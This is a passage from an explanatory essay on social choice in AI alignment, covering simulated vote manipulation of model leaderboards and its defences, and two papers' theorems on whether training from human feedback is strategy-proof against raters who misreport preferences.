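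They also ran a version in which the promoted model never appeared in the new comparisons, and it still rose by five or six places. As in the colour example, but on a larger scale, every vote changed some other model's standing and so indirectly changed the promoted model's.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran similar simulations on more than 100,000 votes covering 55 models and tested for the weaknesses expected of the Borda count. Strategic voting with up to 10,000 added votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often needed fewer than 2,000 votes. The added votes again included comparisons between unrelated models.

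Some of their results involve no false votes. Adding copies of a third model raised some models by up to 15 places, just as adding green to the list made red beat blue. So did adding votes that repeated recorded judgments on prompts in a language where the promoted model did well. The two methods together raised one model by 45 places. The Borda theorem assumes that all pairs appear equally often, but people who choose their own prompts and models can influence what gets compared.

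Even without manipulation, the rankings in the original data also depended on unrelated models. Leaving out one family of models could move another model by up to four places among those that remained. Random variation explained part of this effect, since leaving out the same number of votes at random also moved some models.

Both studies assume that the attacker can often tell which anonymous models wrote the answers. In Min and colleagues' simulations, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six when half of the comparisons stayed anonymous. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate a dataset grows roughly in proportion to its size.

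### Defences and their limits

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught several others, but it missed attackers who mixed in enough ordinary votes. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's expected win rate reduced the rise to six or seven places at the strictest setting. That filter also discards honest votes for models expected to lose, which a leaderboard needs to correct ratings that are too low.

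Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified accounts and checks for voters whose choices always help the same model. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight to counter skewed prompts. They also tested a scoring method that gives more weight to wins by models that already do well. With this method, the largest gain from adding copies of models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

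The change imitates a variant of the Borda count that awards one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documents effective strategic voting and strategic nomination in the Pacific island country of Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Nauru, also in the Pacific, uses the variant, and people there have tried the same strategies, apparently with much less success.

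The leaderboard results come from simulations in which both teams added votes to copies of recorded data, not to the live rankings. These votes were used to rank whole models. The results show how far the influence of votes can spread under the Bradley–Terry method, but they don't document anyone manipulating the training of a reward model.

Reward-model training differs in ways that could make manipulation harder or easier. A paid rater usually can't choose her prompts or add responses to the list, and the developer can limit how many pairs she judges. Her labels also affect a policy only through a large network, so their influence on other prompts is hard to predict. But if she wants to promote a political view or a writing style, she may not need to know which model wrote a response, because she can recognise the view or style in the text.

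## Two theorems on whether training from human feedback is strategy-proof

A rater who wants to promote a political view chooses labels only for their effect on the trained policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues) proves that existing methods let such raters gain by lying, and that any method under which raters can never gain by lying can lose most of the achievable welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) seems to prove the opposite, that ordinary pooled training approaches a strategy-proof rule as raters' labels become more consistent. Both papers assume that a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, as in the earlier examples with detail and warmth.

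### Gaining by overstating a preference

Suppose Ines values only detail and Jonas values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response a has 0.5 points of detail and 0.5 of warmth. Response b has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels and picks the response with the highest total value.

| | Value to Ines, as reported | Value to Jonas | Total |
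|---|---|---|---|
| a, if Ines is honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b, if Ines is honest | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| a, if Ines reports weights of 1 and −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, if Ines reports weights of 1 and −1 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If Ines is honest, the developer picks a and she gets 1/2. If she pretends to dislike warmth, the developer picks b and she gets 3/4, while Jonas's value falls from 1/2 to 0.

Raters can't enter their weights directly, so Ines can only lie through her labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an honest rater labels at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by her true weights, and that a lying rater does the same with some other weights. Ines would pick b over a 56% of the time if she were honest and 68% of the time if she lied. If two responses differed only by one point of warmth, she would pick the colder one 50% of the time if honest and 73% if lying.

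This lie works even with only two responses because the developer adds up how strongly raters prefer each one. A majority vote would count only which response Ines prefers, so she couldn't gain by exaggerating.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the value to the worst-off rater. Suppose Jonas now gives both features a weight of 1/2. If both raters are honest, a is worth 1/2 to each of them and b is worth only 3/8 to Jonas, so the developer picks a. If Ines instead reports weights of 1 and −1, a seems worthless to her and the developer picks b.

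A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose four of five raters give detail a weight of 1, Ines gives warmth a weight of 1, and nobody cares about emoji. Response a has 9.9 points of detail, while b has 0.1 points of warmth and 10 points of emoji. The honest totals are 39.6 for a and 0.1 for b. If the developer accepts weights of up to 4, Ines can claim a weight of 4 on emoji, which brings b's total to 40. The developer then picks b, and the true total falls from 39.6 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that one liar can destroy almost all welfare. The damage depends on the other raters' weights being small compared with the maximum the developer accepts. If all four gave detail a weight of 4, Ines's claim would change nothing.

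### What every strategy-proof method can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure welfare as the policy's average value to the raters. They prove that with $k$ raters, every strategy-proof method achieves at most about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, no matter how many labels are collected.

The proof reduces training to voting. If each response has its own feature, raters' weights can rank the responses in any order. A strategy-proof training method then works as a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule is either a dictatorship or one under which at most two of the responses can ever win.

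Suppose Ines is the dictator among five raters. She values a at 1 and b at 0.99, while the other four value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The method picks a, which has a total value of about 1, although b has a total value of 4.99.

The alternative is a rule that considers only two fixed responses, such as a majority vote between a and b. No rater can gain by lying under it. But if all five raters value c at 1 and both a and b at almost nothing, the result is worth almost nothing to anyone. The exemption for two options still applies here, but the developer has to choose the two options before hearing from the raters.

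Randomizing the rule doesn't avoid the bound. By a later theorem of Gibbard's, strategy-proof random rules are lotteries over dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed options. Suppose each of five raters values a different favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at almost nothing. Picking a random rater's favourite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 4.95. A rule confined to two fixed options could select this compromise only if it were one of the two, which is unlikely when there are many possible compromises.

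The bound describes the worst case, so a strategy-proof method may do much better on ordinary data.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the bound under an extra assumption. It relies on the median, which Hervé Moulin studied in a 1980 paper on voting along a single dimension.

Suppose five raters would like answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length. If the developer uses the average of their reports, honest reports give 230 words, and the rater who wants 400 words can get them by reporting 1,250. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 200 words if she reports any number above 200. She can change it only by reporting less than 200, which would make the answers shorter.

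The method fits a separate model to each rater's labels to estimate her weights and a range of plausible values for them. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Since the true weights are uncertain, it repeats this for every plausible combination of weights and scores each policy by its worst result. The developer deploys the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median of each weight does not guarantee strategy-proofness on its own. Suppose the developer must choose between the same a and b as before, and three raters have these weights:

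| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0.4 |
| Jonas | 0.2 | 0 |
| Kofi | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, a is worth 0.3 and b 0.15, so the developer picks a. Ines slightly prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, while a is worth 0.7. If she reports no interest in warmth, its median weight falls to zero and the developer picks b. She can gain this way because more detail here comes with less warmth.

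Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that a policy can combine any available level of one feature with any available level of the others, so the possible combinations form a box, or hyperrectangle. The best policy for a given set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the median weights matter.

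With an odd number of raters, the median weight on a feature is positive exactly when more than half the raters have a positive weight on it. If the developer knew every weight exactly, the method would therefore use a majority vote to choose either as much or as little of each feature as possible. This is a form of voting by committees and is strategy-proof for the same reason.

The assumption is hard for a language model to satisfy, since a policy can't, for example, make its answers both very thorough and very short. The assumption also excludes the elections behind the $1/k$ bound, because a policy that gives one response more often must give others less often.

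### Why the guarantee is only approximate

The developer has to estimate the weights from random labels, and an estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose Ines gives warmth a weight of 0.1 and judges 100 pairs that each differ by one point of warmth. If she labels honestly, her estimated weight has about a 27% chance of being negative, which would mean she dislikes warmth. If she labels as though her weight were 1, the chance is negligible. So she has a reason to exaggerate her preference, though not to reverse it.

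With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of labels per rater, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the pairs she judges reveal less about the policies that might result. Since $\kappa_i$ depends on the pairs and not on her labels, she can't influence it. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many labels.

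If raters are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare loss by two terms. One scales as $\sqrt{d/k}$ and shrinks as the number of raters, $k$, grows. The other scales as $k\sqrt{d/n}$ and shrinks as the number of labels per rater, $n$, grows. Doubling the number of raters requires four times as many labels from each to keep the second term constant. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate without changing any signs, because stronger labels make the signs easier to estimate.

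The first term rests on the claim that the median weight is close to the average weight when there are many raters. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 80% of raters give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.12, so a warm policy maximises welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the method produces a cold one. Adding more raters from the same population doesn't help, because the median, like any majority vote, doesn't reflect how much the minority cares.

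Other proposals pay raters to be truthful. Rawat describes methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) list as unsolved how to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that raters can't steer a model.

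### A vote on every choice the model will face

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the choices that a deployed model will make. In their setting, a deployment query is a prompt with two possible responses, and the model picks one of them. Let $\alpha_z$ be the list of differences between the first and second response's features on query $z$. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$. The model's impact vector is

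$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\alpha_z\Big],$$

where the average runs over deployment queries. It records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would.

For example, suppose the first response to a query scores two points higher than the second on detail and one point lower on warmth. If the model picks it 90% of the time, this query adds 0.8 to the average for detail and −0.4 to the average for warmth. A rater who gives both features a weight of 1 gains 0.4 over a coin toss, while one who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3 loses 0.4. In general, a rater's welfare is the sum of each of her weights times the corresponding impact, so it depends on the model only through those few impacts.

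Raters report their weights, and the developer uses these only to work out which response each rater would choose on each query. The developer then applies an aggregation rule, which may involve a lottery, to choose a response for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this procedure is strategy-proof if, on every query, extra support never makes a response less likely to win and a response that all raters choose always wins. Majority voting and following a randomly chosen rater both meet these conditions.

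The proof follows the one for voting by committees, with deployment queries in place of pairs. A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and if she reports her true weights, her vote on every query is the one that serves her best.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can reproduce the vote's effect on welfare, either exactly or in the limit. Whatever probabilities the vote assigns to the responses, either one model has exactly the same impact vector or a sequence of models with increasingly large weights approaches it. The sequence is necessary when, for example, all raters agree on every query, because a model with finite weights can't give any response a probability of exactly 1.

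Other methods besides these votes are also strategy-proof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a method is strategy-proof exactly when each rater in effect faces a menu of impacts that depends only on the other raters' reports, and the developer deploys the rater's favourite from that menu. In a majority vote by five raters on one query, a rater's menu contains both responses if the other four split evenly, and only one otherwise. Explicitly listing all such methods remains an open problem.

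### When pooled training works like a vote

Pooled training doesn't ask raters for weights or hold a separate vote on each query. But at the best fit, the derivative of its loss is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\,\alpha_z\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the fitted model's weights, $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first response, and the average is over the training pairs. The Borda theorem depends on the same kind of equation.

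If deployment queries have the same distribution as training pairs, the fitted model has the same effect as a procedure that answers each query by copying a random rater's label. If raters also always report the response they prefer, the copied label is an honest vote. Extra support never hurts a response under this procedure, so both the procedure and pooled training are strategy-proof.

This seems to contradict the example with the door colours, where two supporters of blue gained under pooled training by falsely ranking green above red. Suppose one of them values blue at 10, red at 2 and green at 0, and that users ask the model to choose between each pair of colours equally often:

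| The model's choice | Honest labels | After the two lies | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 42% | 57% | +1.2 |
| Red over green | 82% | 57% | −0.5 |
| Blue over green | 78% | 63% | −1.5 |

She loses 0.8 over the three queries. Her lies make the model choose blue over red more often, but they also make it choose green more often against both other colours. Her total loss is 0.4 times the difference between her values for red and green, however much she likes blue.

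The rater again benefits from the lie if users only ask the model to choose between blue and red, because the deployment queries then differ from the training pairs. The rater also benefits if the model always suggests the colour with the highest score of the three.

In a third case, the policy exaggerates the fitted scores, as language models trained with a small penalty $\beta$ do. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to pick either colour and $\beta$ is 0.1. The two lies then raise the policy's chance of picking blue over red from about 4% to 94%, while its chance of picking red over green falls only from almost 100% to 94%. On the same three queries, the supporter of blue now gains about 7. The equation matches the raters' labels to the fitted model's probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds if the policy's probabilities differ from the model's.

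The same equation applies to training on majority labels, where $\mu_z$ is 0 or 1. A linear model trained on them therefore has the same impact as a majority vote on every query, again provided training pairs match deployment queries. In the earlier example with detail, warmth and humour, lying about one pair could help Jonas only if users asked the fourth prompt much more often than the others. If the developer also gave that prompt more weight in training, the two distributions would match and lying could no longer help him.

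### Why both results can be true

The two papers make different assumptions about the raters and the model:

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts in a report | how strongly a rater prefers each feature | which response a rater prefers on each query |
| What the developer chooses | one policy, which may have to pick among many responses | one of two responses on each query |
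| Which preferences are possible | any ranking of the responses | values that add up across queries |
| Noise in labels | labels are random | labels always match preferences |

Ines's lie in the first example relied on exaggeration, so counting only the direction of each preference would stop it. The $1/k$ bound would still apply, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use only rankings. The bound comes from having to choose one response from three or more.

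The difference shows when five raters have different favourites but the same second choice. If a random rater decides which of the six responses the model picks, the model never picks the shared second choice. If users instead ask the model to choose between the shared second choice and one of the favourites, four of the five raters prefer the shared second choice. A random rater then picks it 80% of the time, and a majority vote always does.

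Preferences matter because of how the choices combine. Both papers allow any weights on the features. But when the model can give only one response, raising the chance of one response lowers the chance of another, and raters cannot vote on separate parts of the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each query can go either way regardless of the others, and that raters value the results independently. The box assumption creates the same situation for features, and a box is the special case in which every query compares two responses that differ in only one feature. In both papers, the positive result comes from splitting a complicated decision into many binary choices.

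This may not describe a chatbot well. A chatbot writes one response out of countless possible ones, and the developer can't know in advance which pairs would best represent that choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known distribution of queries, which may not hold in practice. They also note that the guarantees apply only approximately if training changes the features, as it does when the whole language model is trained.

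### Noise and near-indifference

With random labels, pooled training is not strategy-proof even when training pairs match deployment queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rater then gains by exaggerating all her weights, and that exaggerating more is always better. As she exaggerates more, she approaches a perfectly consistent rater, who always reports the response she prefers.

Most people would call that honest, and it counts as a lie only because both papers define an honest rater under noise as one whose labels vary at random. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as labelling according to different weights, rather than as changing labels afterwards, to avoid confusing manipulation with correcting noise. If Ines's labels vary because she misreads some responses, she can't remove the variation anyway.

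Suppose Ines prefers one of the two responses to a query by a margin of $x$. Her honest label favours that response with probability $\sigma(x)$. If she always labels it as better, her welfare from that query rises by $x(1-\sigma(x))$ times her share of the labels.

| Margin $x$ | Honest label favours her choice | Gain from always reporting it | $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
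| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

She has the most to gain when her preference is moderate. If she is nearly indifferent, the result hardly matters to her, and if her preference is strong, her labels are already consistent.

The last column appears in a bound on how far pooled training is from the random-rater procedure with perfectly consistent labels. If rater $j$ supplies a share $\lambda_j$ of the labels on every query, the distance between the two impact vectors is at most

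$$A\sum_j \lambda_j\, e^{-\eta m_j}.$$

Here $A$ is the average size of the feature differences, and $\eta$ measures how consistent the labels are. The most important quantity is $m_j$, defined in the appendix as rater $j$'s smallest margin on any deployment query. If she is nearly indifferent on even one such query, her term is close to its maximum.

The distance cannot exceed $A/2$, so the bound is informative only if the weighted average of $e^{-\eta m_j}$ is below one half. If all raters have the same smallest margin, this requires each rater to choose their preferred response more than two-thirds of the time, even on the query where their preference is weakest. With thousands of queries, almost every rater will choose their preferred response less often than that on at least one.

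The true distance may still be small, because it depends on an average over queries, and one near-tie among a thousand hardly affects it. The bound is therefore weakest for nearly indifferent raters, but that doesn't mean they have a strong incentive to lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues rule out indifference by assuming that every rater strictly prefers one response on every deployment query, and their aggregation rules accept only votes for one side or the other. They add in a footnote that the developer can break a rater's ties in any way without affecting welfare. This is true of the indifferent rater's own welfare, so her incentives don't change, but other raters may care a great deal about how the developer counts her vote.

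The theorem extends easily to tie labels. On each query, a developer can use any strategy-proof rule for reports with ties, as long as each response can win. With five raters, 62 of the 64 anonymous rules qualify. Pooled training also handles exact indifference well if ties count as half-votes, because a rater who tosses a coin contributes half a vote to each side on average. Noise has the largest effect when preferences are close but not tied.

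Noise is also a problem for the median method, which needs many labels from every rater. In Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the responses by $d = 15$ features and have an average of $n = 57$ comparisons per rater. The factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then about 0.51, before it is multiplied by the constant and $\kappa_i$. Reducing this factor to 0.05 would take 6,000 comparisons from each rater.

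### The same average effect, but different answers

A model can have the same impact as a majority vote on every query without giving the majority's answers. For example, majorities may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, with users asking about each pair equally often. A separate vote on each query follows all three majorities. A reward model trained on this cycle scores all three responses equally, so the deployed model picks either response with equal probability and contradicts the majority half the time.

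Both have an impact vector of zero. A rater who values the responses at $u_a$, $u_b$ and $u_c$ gets half the sum of $u_a-u_b$, $u_b-u_c$ and $u_c-u_a$ from the three votes, and that sum is zero. She also gets zero from the coin tosses, so the two give her the same average welfare.

This is enough for strategy-proofness if raters care only about that average, but not for a developer who has promised to follow the majority on each question or a rater who cares about a particular answer. If one of the three queries concerned a dangerous medical error, the rater might not accept a coin toss there in exchange for better answers elsewhere. An additive welfare model can give that query a very high stake, but it still lets gains on other queries offset any loss on that one.

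### The cost in welfare

Following a random rater can waste all the welfare a model could provide. Suppose there are five raters and two equally common queries. The first response scores one point higher than the second on detail for both queries. On warmth, it scores one point higher for the first query and one point lower for the second. One rater, Ines, gives detail a weight of 4, the other four give it −1, and all five give warmth 0.1.

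The raters' weights on detail cancel out, so the best policy picks the warmer response on each query, which gives a total welfare of 0.25. But each rater chooses based on detail, so Ines wants the first response on both queries and the others want the second. A policy that follows a random rater therefore picks the first response 20% of the time on each query. This gives a total welfare of zero, which is no better than tossing a coin, and a majority vote does no better.

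Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed chances of following each rater, there are preferences for which the method achieves only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This result isn't directly comparable to the limit of $1/k$ because the two papers measure welfare differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues count the whole value of a response, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues count only the gain over choosing between two responses by coin toss, which can be zero even when both responses are useful.

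Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights in four datasets of real preferences and compared the policy that maximises total welfare with following a random person. The losses were moderate. The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating donated kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
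| Choosing between AI responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Distributing donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. These figures compare methods on estimated preferences, and the estimates are imperfect, since the fitted weights predicted only 60% of people's other choices in the moral dilemmas and 74.5% of those between AI responses. The comparison also assumes that everyone reports honestly. This favours the policy that maximises welfare, because that policy depends on how strongly people say they feel and so rewards exaggeration.

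Pooled training, the random-rater method, and even the policy that maximises total welfare would each have left some of the 2,387 raters who chose between AI responses worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for every rater and maximising total welfare subject to that limit. This gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below the minimum. But the method again relies on how strongly raters say they feel, so a rater can gain by exaggerating, as Ines did under MaxMin-RLHF.
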